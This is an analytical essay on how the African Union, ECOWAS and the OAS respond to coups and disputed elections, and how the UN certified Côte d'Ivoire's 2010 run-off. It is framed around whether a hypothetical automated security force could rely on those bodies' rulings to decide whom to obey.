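The Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, on 3 July 2013 after mass protests. The Council suspended Egypt two days later, even though Egypt is one of the Union's most powerful members. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the defence minister who had led the takeover, won the presidency in May 2014 with an official 97% of the vote. The Council readmitted Egypt on 17 June, and Sisi chaired the Union in 2019. Egypt had not ratified the Charter, so Article 25(4)'s ban on takeover leaders standing in the elections that follow did not bind it as a treaty, but the Union's heads of state had adopted the same ban in a 2010 decision.

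The same happened in Gabon. General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew President Ali Bongo in August 2023, and the Council suspended the country the next day. Nguema stood in the presidential election of 12 April 2025 and won about 90% of the vote. The Council lifted the suspension later that month without even reaffirming Article 25(4). Dersso and Shewadeg regard this as a significant rupture.

Guinea took more than four years to go from coup to readmission. Special forces under Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew Alpha Condé in September 2021. A referendum in September 2025 approved a constitution that let members of the junta stand for election and lengthened presidential terms. That December, ECOWAS heads of state noted Guinea's progress "with satisfaction" in their *Final Communique* (2025). Doumbouya won the presidential election on 28 December. On 22 January 2026, the chair of the African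 Union Commission told the Peace and Security Council that Guinea had returned to constitutional order and urged it to lift the country's suspension, according to the African Union's *AUC Chairperson informed AU Peace and Security Council members* (2026). The Council lifted the suspension the same day.

ECOWAS lifted its sanctions too. ISS argues that this broke Article 12 of the bloc's 2012 act on sanctions, which bars coup perpetrators and their accomplices from standing for president and forbids member states to recognise governments that come to power this way. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026) lists Doumbouya among the heads of state at the bloc's July 2026 summit, which called on Guinea-Bissau's junta to restore constitutional order swiftly. Any force that relied on ECOWAS to identify lawful presidents would now be relying partly on Doumbouya.

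The Council readmitted Egypt about three weeks after its election, Gabon less than three weeks after, and Guinea 25 days after. It seems to follow the rule that a country can return once it has held an election the Council is willing to accept, whoever wins, which is not the rule in the Charter. The Sudanese constitutional scholar Sami Saeed describes the sequence of transition, new constitution, election and reinstatement as the model the Union now urges on the remaining countries.

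Dersso and Shewadeg argue that this practice makes coups worthwhile again. They say coup leaders most want to be recognized as legitimate rulers, and under Article 25(4) even a successful coup could not lead to lawful office. Other officers then learned from Chad that a junta might escape suspension, and from Gabon that a suspended junta could regain its standing by winning an election. Dersso and Shewadeg call the result a moral hazard because each act of leniency makes the next coup look less risky. They argue that member states have not legally abandoned Article 25(4), and they want the Council to reaffirm it publicly even though the Council has failed to enforce it.

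The dates support only part of this argument. Nine of the eleven coups happened before Gabon's readmission in April 2025, and the first, in Mali in August 2020, came before the Council spared Chad. So leniency since 2021 cannot have started the wave, although officers could already have drawn the same lesson from Egypt. The argument is stronger for juntas already in power. Once they know that winning an election will end their isolation, they have a reason to hold one under rules they wrote themselves.

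This outcome was not inevitable. Kanté and colleagues found that in the previous round of West African military transitions, between 2008 and 2015, power passed to an elected civilian government within about 17 months on average. ECOWAS used to press juntas to organise elections, and according to ISS, the juntas never ran in them. The African Union suspended Madagascar for almost five years after Andry Rajoelina took power in 2009, until the country held an election in which he did not run. But he won the next election, in 2018, and soldiers overthrew him in October 2025.

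### The case for engagement

Supporters of engagement make a serious argument that suspension can make a war harder to end. Saeed describes a "mediation gap", in which the Union shuts out the officers it needs to negotiate with and loses influence over them. The officers turn to non-democratic partners, aid dries up, and nationalists portray the Union as a hostile outsider.

Since April 2023 the Council has held informal meetings with the suspended countries' representatives to keep contact without readmitting anyone, with the eighteenth round in February 2026. Diplomats from those countries told ISS that the meetings gave them a hearing they did not get in formal sessions, and Council members said the talks helped them follow progress towards elections. But Mali and Burkina Faso unilaterally postponed elections they had agreed with the Union. ISS concludes that the dialogue, without coercion,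 has not produced the change in behaviour the Council wanted.

The African Union Peace and Security Council has to talk to whoever controls the troops when it mediates, and its language reflects this. But it also acts as a certifier, which requires it to disregard who controls them, or its ruling will just repeat the outcome of the coup. The Council discussed Burkina Faso and Niger on 27 July 2026, and its *Communiqué* (2026) commended both countries for their progress, asked for development projects there and called for a prompt return to constitutional order. It set no deadline. Human diplomats can tell courtesy from recognition in such a text, but an automated system scanning it for signs of legitimacy might not.

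### Sudan

The Council imposed both its slowest suspension and one of its fastest on Sudan. When the army removed Omar al-Bashir on 11 April 2019, the Council gave the officers 15 days to hand power to civilians. African leaders at a meeting hosted by Sisi in Cairo then asked for more time, and the Council allowed up to 60 more days. It suspended Sudan only on 6 June, three days after security forces attacked a protest camp in Khartoum and killed more than a hundred people.

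Sudan's army seized power again on 25 October 2021, this time from the civilian-led transitional government. The Council suspended Sudan the next day until the effective restoration of that government. It has kept the suspension in place since, including after war broke out in April 2023 between the army under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces.

Egypt and Algeria tried to end Sudan's suspension from the African Union on 12 February 2026, at a Peace and Security Council meeting chaired by Egypt's foreign minister. Many members opposed them, according to a Sudanese civilian alliance quoted in Dabanga's *African Peace and Security Council declines to lift Sudan’s AU suspension*. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan remains suspended as African Union summit begins in Ethiopia* (2026) reported that the minister said afterwards that members had failed to reach consensus.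 Egypt held the chair and had a direct interest in the outcome, so its failure to get the suspension lifted is good evidence that one determined government cannot steer the Council by itself.

The African Union has let Gabon and Guinea back in but kept Sudan out, even though coup leaders still rule all three. These decisions are consistent if the test is whether a country has held an election since its coup, because Sudan has not. Burhan, Sudan's coup leader, could presumably meet that test too if the war allowed a vote.

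Rival governments also claim to rule Sudan. Allies of the Rapid Support Forces announced one, and the Council told all member states and partners not to recognise it. At the same meeting, the Council welcomed the army-backed transitional government's return to Khartoum but left Sudan suspended from the Union. An automated force in Sudan could infer that it must not obey the Rapid Support Forces' government. It would have no clear answer on whether to obey Burhan, because the Union deals with his officials while keeping Sudan suspended.

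The Union's organs also began to diverge during 2026. Sudan Tribune's *African Union envoys hold first post-coup talks in Sudan* (2026) reports that a Council delegation met Burhan in Khartoum on 16 August, the first such visit since the coup. People familiar with the trip told Sudan Tribune that it concerned the war, not Sudan's membership. The chair of the Union's Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, went further and moved closer to Burhan's position by widening the guest list for Sudanese peace talks on his own initiative, according to Africa Intelligence's *The African Union's unilateral move has shaken the Quintet* (2026). A Sudanese civilian alliance complained that the Commission's stance went against charters and rules, according to The National's *African Union Commission under fire for endorsing inconclusive Sudan dialogue call* (2026). In October, Sudan's foreign minister announced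 that Youssouf was expected in Sudan to discuss its membership. A rule requiring a force to follow "the African Union" would have to specify which organ it meant.

The Council has given some of this work to a new sub-committee on sanctions. In February 2026 it asked the sub-committee to identify, within three months, the outsiders funding and arming Sudan's war and to propose ways of curbing them. The sub-committee's second meeting, on 15 July, dealt instead with preventing unconstitutional changes of government. The Council considered the results on 27 July. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) on the subject mentions recommendations for strengthening sanctions but does not list them. It encourages the sub-committee to keep monitoring the suspended states and to advise on their transitions, but does not name those states or impose any new penalty. ISS thinks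 the sub-committee could become an effective enforcement body if the Union gives it the means.

### Niger, the Sahel exit and Benin

ECOWAS reacted to the coup in Niger on 26 July 2023 with the harshest measures it had used in any of the recent cases. On 30 July its heads of state closed the borders, froze Niger's assets, and cut off electricity and trade in essential goods, including food and medicine. They demanded the reinstatement of President Mohamed Bazoum within a week and threatened force. On 10 August they activated the bloc's standby force.

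The African Union's Council gave the soldiers who took power in Niger 15 days, a different deadline from the one ECOWAS had set. On 14 August it declined to endorse an intervention and asked for a study of the likely consequences. It suspended Niger at the same meeting but did not publish the decision until 22 August. The two organisations agreed that the coup was illegal and that Bazoum was the rightful president, but disagreed about how to respond.

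ECOWAS's threat to use force against Niger's junta failed. Mali and Burkina Faso, also under military rule, announced on 31 July that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war. In September the three countries formed a defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. Food prices in the markets of Niamey, Niger's capital, rose an average of 75%, which turned public anger against ECOWAS and strengthened the junta. ECOWAS lifted the sanctions on 24 February 2024 with Bazoum still in detention.

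By then the three governments had announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. They called its sanctions illegal and inhumane and accused it of failing to help them against jihadists. Their departure took effect on 29 January 2025. Sow and Li suspect that they also wanted to escape ECOWAS's rules on restoring constitutional order quickly. Each of the three has since adopted a renewable five-year transition. The African Union's rules still apply to them, but ECOWAS has lost jurisdiction over three of the countries where coups have been most frequent. At its July 2026 summit, ECOWAS was negotiating future relations with the three as a single bloc.

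Kanté and colleagues compared ECOWAS's sanctions after six coups and found that they were not applied uniformly. They varied with the circumstances of the coup, the junta's willingness to cooperate, and what ECOWAS was able to do. Guinea has a coastline and its own currency, so border closures and a freeze at the regional central bank would have hurt it less than they hurt landlocked Niger. The severity of a sanction is therefore a poor guide to how unlawful ECOWAS considers a government.

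Benin got much faster help. On 7 December 2025 soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. By that evening Talon had said on air that the situation was under control, and ECOWAS had ordered in troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone, according to DW's *Benin* (2025). Benin's government credited its own army with defeating the coup, while JURIST's *ECOWAS declares state of emergency as coups threaten rule of law* (2025) credited Nigerian intervention.

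The different responses to Niger and Benin are easier to defend than the different treatment of Togo and Chad. In Benin, the president was free and most of the army was on his side, so the troops arrived to support a working government. In Niger, they would have had to fight one army, and possibly three, to free a captive president. But the comparison suggests that ECOWAS can act decisively for a president who still controls his forces and struggles to help one who has lost control of them, which is when an automated force would most need its ruling.

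A week after the deployment, the bloc's leaders praised it and asked for new rules to allow rapid intervention against attempted coups. In the same communiqué, they welcomed the approaching election in Guinea, where the leader of the 2021 coup was a candidate. They also threatened targeted sanctions over the coup in Guinea-Bissau, but did not repeat the threat at their July 2026 summit.

### Presidents who stay on

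Guinea shows how differently ECOWAS treats soldiers and civilians. In 2020 President Condé changed the constitution, which allowed him to run for a third term. He won, and ECOWAS did not sanction him. When the army overthrew him in 2021, ECOWAS suspended the country. Supporters of the coup could reasonably ask why ECOWAS treated only the coup as an offence.

Sow and Li list other cases where critics see the same double standard, including constitutional changes in Togo in 2019 and 2024 and the contested delay of Senegal's election in 2024. In Côte d'Ivoire, President Alassane Ouattara won a fourth term in October 2025 after leading opponents were disqualified. ECOWAS later listed the Ivorian vote among the region's peaceful elections.

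The law explains part of the inconsistency. The 2001 protocol restricts changes to electoral law only in the six months before a vote, and presidents have learned to make their changes earlier. Niger's Mamadou Tandja instead changed the constitution within that period in 2009 to prolong his rule. ECOWAS suspended Niger that October and stopped recognizing him as the lawful president when his term ended in December. Sow and Li take this as a sign that ECOWAS applies the rule to the cases it covers, and that the alleged double standard comes mainly from a gap in the law.

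This defence does not work for the African Union, because its Charter covers undemocratic constitutional changes whenever they happen. The Council has not yet suspended a state on that ground. Dersso and Shewadeg want it to respond more firmly to manipulated term limits and rigged elections, partly because tolerating them lets soldiers present themselves as correcting an abuse.

Both organisations acted against incumbents who had plainly lost elections, in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and The Gambia in 2016–17. In each country the national electoral commission had already announced the challenger's victory. An incumbent who controls the commission or the candidate list can avoid such a clear defeat.

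ECOWAS has tried twice to close its legal gap by revising the 2001 protocol, in 2015 and again from 2021. The draft would limit presidents to two terms and treat constitutional changes that prolong their rule as unconstitutional. Sow and Li's interviewees named Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, The Gambia and Togo as the states that had done most to block the changes, and by 2025 Togo seemed to be the last open opponent. To win Togo's consent, one proposed compromise would apply the limit to its president, whose post is now largely ceremonial, and exempt the head of government, who holds the real power and is the person the limit was meant to restrain.

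The ECOWAS Parliament asked in 2025 for an explicit ban on third presidential terms, according to Foroyaa's *ECOWAS Parliament Adopts Resolution Opposing Presidential Third Terms*, but the request had little effect. ISS reports that a final draft of the revised ECOWAS rules has existed since 2023, but member states object to its term limits, its restrictions on constitutional manipulation and its means of enforcement. ISS also reports that no summit since July 2024 has mentioned the revision.

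The new protocol would constrain the same heads of state who would have to adopt it. Their rules of procedure allow decisions by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, but in practice they decide by consensus behind closed doors, so outsiders seldom learn which governments blocked a measure. Sow and Li recommend formal votes on questions of democracy, with each state's position made public.

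### Delay, reversed rulings and missed cases

Delay is the easiest fault to measure. The Council's fastest suspensions came the day after the coup, but in Benin the outcome was clear by the first evening. An automated force would have to decide whom to obey before even a prompt ruling arrived. Slow rulings lengthen the wait, which was 56 days in Sudan in 2019 and, counting to publication, 27 days in Niger in 2023. A late ruling can still be correct, however, and a force that had kept obeying Niger's last undisputed president would have been on the side the Council eventually took.

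Reversed rulings do more damage, because they reward a coup leader for holding on. A force in Guinea that refused Doumbouya's orders for as long as the suspension lasted would have refused them for 52 months and then started to obey him. No country can go that long without a working police force, so the force's designers would face heavy pressure to add an exception for whoever was in charge. If they instead made the first ruling permanent, the force would have to distinguish a coup leader's return through an election from a genuine handover like Niger's in 2011. The Council's rulings would not help it do so, because the Council lifted the suspension in both situations.

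Missed cases are worse still, because a force cannot correct for them by waiting or by ignoring later decisions. When the Council does not suspend a country, it may have found nothing wrong, failed to agree, or decided that the government was too useful to lose. The cases it misses are fairly predictable and tend to involve a signed resignation, a court judgment, a referendum held early enough, or an army that other states need. A president or general who knew that a force acted on these rulings could plan a takeover to avoid suspension. In Chad, the force would have had no suspension to act on in 2021 or when Mahamat Déby won his election three years later.

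## How consistently the OAS applies its Democratic Charter

The OAS has suspended only one country under its Democratic Charter, Honduras in 2009, while the African Union has imposed at least 20 suspensions since 2005. OAS members have used the Charter's milder measures much more often. They agree quickly when soldiers move against a president but respond less reliably when an incumbent steals an election. Their response then depends heavily on whether the incumbent has powerful allies.

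### Thirty-eight crises

The best available count is in Palestini's *Why is the collective protection of democracy in the Americas*, an essay for the Charter's twentieth anniversary in 2021. By then, 38 political crises had come to the organisation's attention. In 42% of them (16), the member states concluded that there had been no interruption of the democratic order or alteration of the constitutional regime, and took no action under the Charter. They applied it in the other 22 or so, though Palestini sets a low bar for enforcement by counting a mere declaration of support.

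The member states made these judgements themselves, and a decision not to act can be correct. Brazil's Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 through impeachment, a procedure in Brazil's constitution. Palestini considers the process irregular and faults the OAS for responding only with a press release from the Secretary General. But a government could reasonably hold that a legislature using its own powers, even for bad reasons, has not broken the constitutional order.

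The OAS's response to the assault on the United States Capitol in January 2021 is harder to excuse. The General Secretariat condemned the attack without mentioning the Charter. When army units briefly occupied the centre of La Paz in June 2024, the General Assembly condemned them unanimously within a day, as MercoPress (2024) reported. Its resolution cited Article 4 of the Charter, on the subordination of state institutions to civilian authority, and the delegates named Luis Arce as the constitutional president whose orders the soldiers had defied. That revolt also failed, so the fact that the Capitol attack failed and left nothing to restore does not seem to justify omitting the Charter. The Bolivian ruling is about as good as a designer could want, though it came after the revolt was over.

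The count of 38 therefore doesn't give an error rate. Suppose all 22 uses of the Charter were justified. If 12 of the 16 dismissed crises were harmless, the OAS missed four breaches out of 26 and caught 85% of them. If only four were harmless, it missed 12 out of 34 and caught 65%. Neither figure includes crises that nobody brought to the OAS.

Palestini also asks whether the Charter worked when members did apply it. Sometimes they use it preventively, to back a president facing unrest. The president usually has other reasons for surviving, so Palestini thinks crediting the Charter would be an overinterpretation. In nine cases the OAS tried to reverse an event such as a coup or electoral fraud, and it roughly achieved its goal in three. He discounts two of those, Venezuela in 2002 and Honduras in 2009. The third is Bolivia in 2008, where the OAS and a newer South American bloc, UNASUR, helped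 defend President Evo Morales's government against an attempted secession. This looks more like prevention than reversal, because Morales never lost office.

### Venezuela in 2002 and Honduras in 2009

The Charter was seven months old when Venezuelan officers detained President Hugo Chávez in the early hours of 12 April 2002, after a day of protests and killings in Caracas. The business leader Pedro Carmona declared himself president and dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court. The White House at first blamed Chávez's government for the crisis. Other governments in the region condemned the coup, and on 13 April the OAS Permanent Council also condemned it, invoking the Charter. The Council called for a return to democratic institutions but did not name Chávez as the rightful president.

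By then Carmona's support in the army was collapsing. Loyal troops brought Chávez back early on 14 April, before the General Assembly session the Council had called for the 18th. Venezuelan soldiers and crowds had produced the outcome the OAS wanted, and Palestini judges the Charter's role marginal at most.

Honduras tested the Charter more thoroughly. President Manuel Zelaya planned to hold a poll on rewriting the constitution, though the courts had ruled the poll illegal. At dawn on the day of the poll, 28 June 2009, soldiers took him from his house and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery, and swore in the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti, to replace him.

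The same day, the Permanent Council demanded Zelaya's return. The General Assembly then gave Micheletti 72 hours to comply, and on 4 July it suspended Honduras by 33 votes to none. Micheletti had meanwhile announced that Honduras was leaving the organisation, but the OAS disregarded this because it did not accept that his government could act for the country.

This ruling was fast and unanimous and named the lawful president, but it did not return him to office. Micheletti stayed in power through months of mediation and the scheduled presidential election of 29 November, which Porfirio Lobo won. Thomas Legler, a professor of international relations, writes in Americas Quarterly's *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain* that Washington had allegedly promised not to recognise the winner unless Zelaya first returned to power. When it seemed to drop that condition, he writes,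 governments across the hemisphere felt betrayed.

Lobo took office on 27 January 2010, when Zelaya's term ran out. The suspension lasted another 16 months, until 1 June 2011, four days after Zelaya came home under an accord that Colombia and Venezuela had brokered. Only Ecuador voted against readmission.

An automated force following the OAS would have obeyed Zelaya for seven months and then had no president to obey. Lobo's critics had a serious argument that a vote held under a coup government could not be fair, but the OAS never formally ruled on it. It readmitted Honduras in 2011, after Zelaya's exile ended. Still, Micheletti had not stood in the election, so the OAS at least avoided the African Union's practice in Gabon and Guinea of readmitting a country under its coup leader.

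### Two disputed elections

The OAS's clearest failure over an election also occurred in Honduras. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran for a second term in November 2017, after a court set aside the constitution's ban on re-election. With more than half the tally sheets counted, his rival Salvador Nasralla led by about five points. The count then slowed, the computer system went down for a time, and Hernández moved ahead. On 17 December the electoral tribunal declared Hernández the winner by about 1.5 points.

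The OAS observers had found serious irregularities, including intrusions into the electoral computer system, and concluded they could not be certain of the result. Secretary General Luis Almagro called for a new election the same day. Mexico recognised Hernández two days later and the United States followed on 22 December. The Permanent Council never discussed the matter, according to Palestini, who thinks the quick recognitions discredited both Almagro and the observers.

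He suggests that Washington's political affinity with Hernández and its concerns about migration and drug trafficking explain the decision. Neither is relevant to who won. Concern about drug trafficking proved an especially poor reason for trusting Hernández, since a New York jury convicted him in 2024 of conspiring to bring cocaine into the United States. President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

A force that took its instructions from "the OAS" would have had no clear instruction to follow, because Secretary General Almagro asked for a new vote, the Permanent Council was silent, and the most powerful members congratulated Hernández. Giving Almagro the final word would not have settled who was president either. Doubts serious enough to justify a new election did not show that Nasralla had won the first, and somebody would have had to command the police until the rerun.

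Guatemala turned out better. Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate whom few had expected to reach the run-off, won the presidency in August 2023 by more than 20 points. Prosecutors had already persuaded a judge to suspend his party. They later raided the electoral tribunal, seized records and, in December, argued that the election was void. The OAS had observed both rounds and vouched for the result. The outgoing president, Alejandro Giammattei, had invited it to accompany the handover, so the Charter's requirement of government consent was not an obstacle.

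On inauguration day, 14 January 2024, Congress delayed the ceremony for hours. Almagro and the foreign delegations publicly called on Congress to hand over power as the constitution required, and Arévalo took the oath shortly after midnight. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2025) concludes that the OAS "arguably helped ensure" the transfer through its observation and diplomacy.

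The OAS's influence on the outcome in Guatemala is arguable, because much else pushed in the same direction. Indigenous leaders kept up protests for more than three months, and Guatemala's Constitutional Court ordered Congress to let the inauguration proceed. In December the United States had imposed visa restrictions on almost 300 Guatemalans, including more than 100 members of Congress. The OAS was also backing a result that the national tribunal had certified, which is much easier than overturning one, as it would have had to do in Honduras.

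Guatemala also shows how people could get around a rule requiring an automated force to consult the OAS when two people claim the presidency. Arévalo's opponents sent police with judges' warrants while nobody disputed that Giammattei was still president. A force following that rule would have had no reason to consult the OAS and could have carried out every raid.

### Bolivia and Nicaragua in 2026

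In 2026 the OAS backed an elected president in Bolivia and confronted an authoritarian government in Nicaragua. Bolivia's crisis began as protests over economic demands and grew into a campaign to force out President Rodrigo Paz, who had taken office in November 2025. Roadblocks isolated La Paz for seven weeks, and at least 14 people died because they could not reach medical care in time, according to El Deber's *En el cierre de su asamblea, la OEA respalda al Gobierno*.

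On 24 June the General Assembly declared its solidarity with the Bolivian government and people, and encouraged the government to take "necessary, legal and proportional" measures to restore order. It also welcomed a high-level mission of member states. Dominguez (2026) reports in *Panamá lidera misión de alto nivel de la OEA en Bolivia* that the mission reached La Paz only after the protesters had lifted the blockades. Paz stayed in office, but Palestini warns against crediting the Charter in preventive cases like this one. The resolution would have confirmed to an automated police force whose orders counted, but it would have been much less help in deciding how much force was proportional at a given roadblock.

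Nicaragua left the OAS in November 2023, two years after giving notice. In July 2026 President Daniel Ortega, who governs jointly with his wife, Rosario Murillo, announced that the country would stop holding elections. On 19 August the Permanent Council voted 29 to one to call an urgent meeting of foreign ministers, with Brazil against and Mexico abstaining (Elhabbal, *OAS council approves call for foreign ministers’ meeting on Nicaragua crackdown*). The council declared that representative democracy "no longer exists" in Nicaragua, according to ICTJ's *International Body Votes to Convene Emergency Meeting over Nicaragua* (2026).

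The United States wanted the ministers to meet before September, when Nicaragua's legislature was due to take up the changes. Secretary General Albert Ramdin pressed for financial sanctions and travel bans (Cruz, 2026, *OAS Chief Pushes Nicaragua Foreign Ministers Meeting*). The September meeting was postponed to 2 October, 44 days after the vote, a delay the old ten-day limit would not have allowed. By then the legislature had shut the opposition out of elections.

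OAS ministers agreed to form a voluntary group of members that would seek a "prompt and direct dialogue with the authorities" in Nicaragua and report within 60 days. CR Hoy's *Países de la OEA acuerdan crear un grupo de negociación con Nicaragua* (2026) notes that the OAS could not impose collective sanctions on a state that had left. The ministers adopted the text by consensus, but Brazil and Uruguay recorded reservations about describing Nicaragua as a danger to regional security. Mexico declined to support the text, according to Aristegui Noticias' *México no apoya resolución en la OEA que exige elecciones*.

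Mexico's representative, Alejandro Encinas, objected that calling the crisis in Nicaragua a regional threat "could open the door" to actions beyond the organisation's powers, according to Mexico Solidarity's *Mexico Rejects Considering Nicaragua’s Situation a Regional Threat at the OAS*. A diplomat involved in the October negotiations told AFP that some countries feared such wording might later invite military force. This was a reasonable worry, since American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, nine months earlier. A government can believe that Ortega has destroyed democracy and still vote against a text that might help to justify an invasion.

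The negotiating group took another month to assemble. La Nación's *Costa Rica y nueve países de la OEA crean la comisión* reports that the group has ten members, including Brazil and the United States, and that Nicaragua's government had not responded to it by 3 November.

An automated security force would have trouble telling from these decisions whether to obey Ortega. In August the Council declared that representative democracy had ceased to exist in Nicaragua, which suggests that he had no democratic claim to obedience. In October the ministers deplored the "continuing dismantling" of democracy, which suggests that some of it was left, and offered to talk to the authorities. Neither the Council nor the ministers proposed another authority for the force to obey.

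### Why the members apply the Charter unevenly

*Enforcing peoples’ right to democracy* (Palestini and Martinelli, 2023) examines why the OAS acted in some crises and not in others. Palestini and Martinelli compared coups, electoral frauds and takeovers by presidents between 2001 and 2020, and traced how governments, secretaries general and civil society groups influenced the decisions. They found that enforcement required the support of the United States, Mexico and Brazil. An activist Secretary General working with civil society could not bring it about without those three countries, and was not necessary when all three supported it.

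Honduras in 2017 fits this finding well. Nicaragua in 2026 fits less well, because the Permanent Council convened the ministers without support from Brazil or Mexico. The 29 votes in favor also met the two-thirds threshold that the Congressional Research Service gives for most Council decisions, which is stricter than the simple majority Nikken described. But the meeting produced only a text that Brazil could accept with a footnote and a negotiating group that included Brazil. The two countries apparently could no longer keep a crisis off the agenda, though they may still have limited the outcome.

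Legler observes that governments on both the left and the right try to prevent the Charter from being used against their own side. His examples are the lack of collective action over President Nayib Bukele's erosion of democracy in El Salvador, and the refusal of Mexico and Brazil to back the meeting on Nicaragua. He adds that the United States has used the Charter against left-wing adversaries while overlooking abuses by friendly governments.

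Brazilian diplomats told a visiting scholar that quiet persuasion had helped to resolve crises in Honduras, Paraguay and Venezuela (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). The scholar wondered whether this caution was also a hypocritical way to accommodate useful partners. The same party governed Brazil in 2015 and in August 2026, so Brazil's vote on Nicaragua cannot show whether it acted from diplomatic habit or political sympathy. Ideology does not explain every vote, since conservative governments voted to suspend Honduras on behalf of Zelaya, an ally of Chávez.

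OAS members have invoked the Charter mostly against small countries. Palestini counts four uses each for Venezuela and Bolivia, three for Nicaragua and two for Ecuador. He thinks government representatives find it almost inconceivable to enforce the Charter against a large state, particularly one that funds the organisation. The United States owes 49.99% of the regular dues. Bias may not explain all of the imbalance, because democracy breaks down more often in poor countries, and many of the region's small states are poor. A fair test would compare similar crises in large and small countries. The failed assaults on democracy in Washington and La Paz come close to that, and members invoked the Charter only for La Paz.

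The underlying problem is that no independent body enforces the Charter. The region's human rights commission and court have no role in enforcing it, as Palestini and Martinelli point out. The decisions are made by ambassadors representing presidents, who know that a precedent set against a colleague could one day apply to them. This favours whoever holds the presidency, including elected presidents who weaken courts and legislatures. A security force that relied on the OAS would inherit that bias, and would protect a sitting president from a general more dependably than it would protect a challenger from a sitting president.

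Moving enforcement to the Secretary General or the human rights commission might help. Palestini considers such a move unlikely because the member states would have to give up a power they now monopolise. Member states have also worked through other bodies, so an incumbent who dislikes one certifier may be able to find another. South American governments set up UNASUR in 2008 with its own democracy rules and election observers, and in 2017 several Latin American states formed the Lima Group to press for a change of government in Venezuela outside the OAS.

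### Modest effects

Legler accepts that members have applied the Charter inconsistently and unequally, but argues for keeping it because it has proved its worth in "modest yet meaningful ways". It gives governments a series of steps short of suspension, and it lets observers declare publicly that an election was not free and fair. Others can use it too. Guatemala's government has asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on the right to democracy, and human rights groups have supported the request since 2024.

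Palestini's figures do not refute this, because they measure whether the OAS reversed a breach, and coups that the rule deterred would not appear in a list of crises. Nobody can count the deterred coups, so the claim is difficult to check. Guatemala is the best evidence for it, because the legislators under pressure there could still change their minds.

That kind of influence would have little effect on an automated force. A legislator may hesitate because observers, neighbours and protesters all disapprove, even if none of them could have stopped him alone. A machine that checks only for a formal OAS ruling would not detect their combined disapproval.

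## How an outside body can establish who won an election

To find out who won an election, a regional body usually sends observers, who watch the campaign and the voting, visit some of the polling stations and report on how well the election was run. This often isn't enough to establish the winner. In Honduras in 2017, the OAS observers could say that they were not certain of the result, but they had no full count of their own to replace it.

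An election certifier has more authority than an observer and needs more evidence. Théroux-Bénoni (2012), in *Lessons for UN Electoral Certification from the 2010 Disputed Presidential Poll*, points out that observers cannot act when irregularities undermine a vote, and that candidates may ignore their conclusions. A certifier has a mandate to rule on the result, but needs the figures from every polling station to do this well.

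Few elections have had an outside certifier. The United Nations certified votes in Timor-Leste in 2007 and Nepal in 2008. In 2010 it certified an election in Côte d'Ivoire it had not organised, as a regional body would normally have to do. When the opposition in the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked for UN certification in 2011, the UN's envoy replied that his mission had no mandate to provide it.

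### Consent and a mandate in Côte d'Ivoire

A failed coup in September 2002 grew into a rebellion that took over the north of Côte d'Ivoire. The rebels and the opposition wanted the UN to run the next elections, but President Laurent Gbagbo objected on grounds of national sovereignty. In April 2005 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, brokered a compromise called the Pretoria Agreement. The UN would take part in the work of the electoral commission and of the Constitutional Council, the court that rules on election disputes and proclaims final results.

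Over the next two years, the Security Council turned this vague role into a power to certify the election. Gbagbo rejected a resolution that let the UN's election envoy settle disputes, and in 2007 he asked the UN to limit itself to technical advice. His opponents insisted that he honor the Pretoria agreement. He then agreed that the UN could certify the election but not settle disputes, and in July 2007 Resolution 1765 gave the job to the head of the UN mission in the country, a post that Choi Young-jin held during the 2010 election.

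In April 2008 Gbagbo signed an ordinance that wrote the certifier into the electoral code. It required the commission to send Choi a copy of every tally sheet, and each polling station received a special envelope addressed to him. Théroux-Bénoni thinks Choi could not have certified the election credibly without this arrangement. It is also the step most obviously missing from later cases.

Resolution 1765 asked for confirmation that every stage of the process offered the guarantees needed for open, free, fair and transparent elections. It did not expressly ask who had won. As Choi (2010), in *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round*, explains, he filled in the mandate with five criteria, which he developed in consultation with the Ivorian parties and others involved:

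- There was enough security for voters and candidates to take part fully.
- The process was inclusive.
- Candidates had fair access to the state media, which stayed neutral.
- The voter lists were credible and all parties accepted them.
- The results came from a transparent process, and everyone either accepted them or challenged them peacefully through the proper channels.

Choi planned to make formal statements only on the voter list and the results, and to certify the rest tacitly unless something went badly wrong. He certified the list on 24 September 2010 and the first-round result on 12 November. *Statement on the Certification of the Final Result of the First Round* (Choi, 2010) cites the same mandate and criteria.

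Such broad criteria left him room to negotiate, but they also gave the losing side grounds for objection. The Constitutional Council later justified cancelling votes in the north by claiming that there had been no peace there. An automated force could not apply most of the criteria itself, because someone has to judge whether a broadcaster was neutral or a region secure. Adding up tally sheets requires much less judgement.

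### Five days from vote to ruling

Gbagbo faced Alassane Ouattara in the run-off on 28 November 2010. Choi had prepared three ways to find out who won, which the UN mission later described (UNOCI, 2010). The mission had placed 721 staff members at 721 pre-selected polling stations, and they telephoned in the results posted there. Another 19 agents collected totals from the 19 regional electoral commissions. At the mission's headquarters, hundreds of staff worked day and night to add up the votes on about 20,000 tally sheets and check each sheet for signs of fraud.

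Someone could have altered the sheets on their way to Choi through the electoral commission. The telephone reports were a check against this, because his staff had seen the figures at 721 stations, about 3.6% of the total, before the sheets left. If a forger had altered only 1% of sheets at random, the chance that none came from those stations would have been below one in a thousand. A forger who knew where the UN had put its people could have avoided those stations, so a certifier should keep the locations secret until voting starts.

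The national count broke down during this work. The electoral commission was divided, and on 30 November the security forces increased what they called their protection of its headquarters. On the afternoon of 2 December the commission's president, Youssouf Bakayoko, announced at a hotel in Abidjan that Ouattara had won by 54.10% to 45.90%. That evening the president of the Constitutional Council, Paul Yao N'Dré, declared the announcement void because the commission had missed its three-day deadline. On 3 December he cancelled the votes from nine northern departments and proclaimed Gbagbo the winner by 51.45% to 48.55%.

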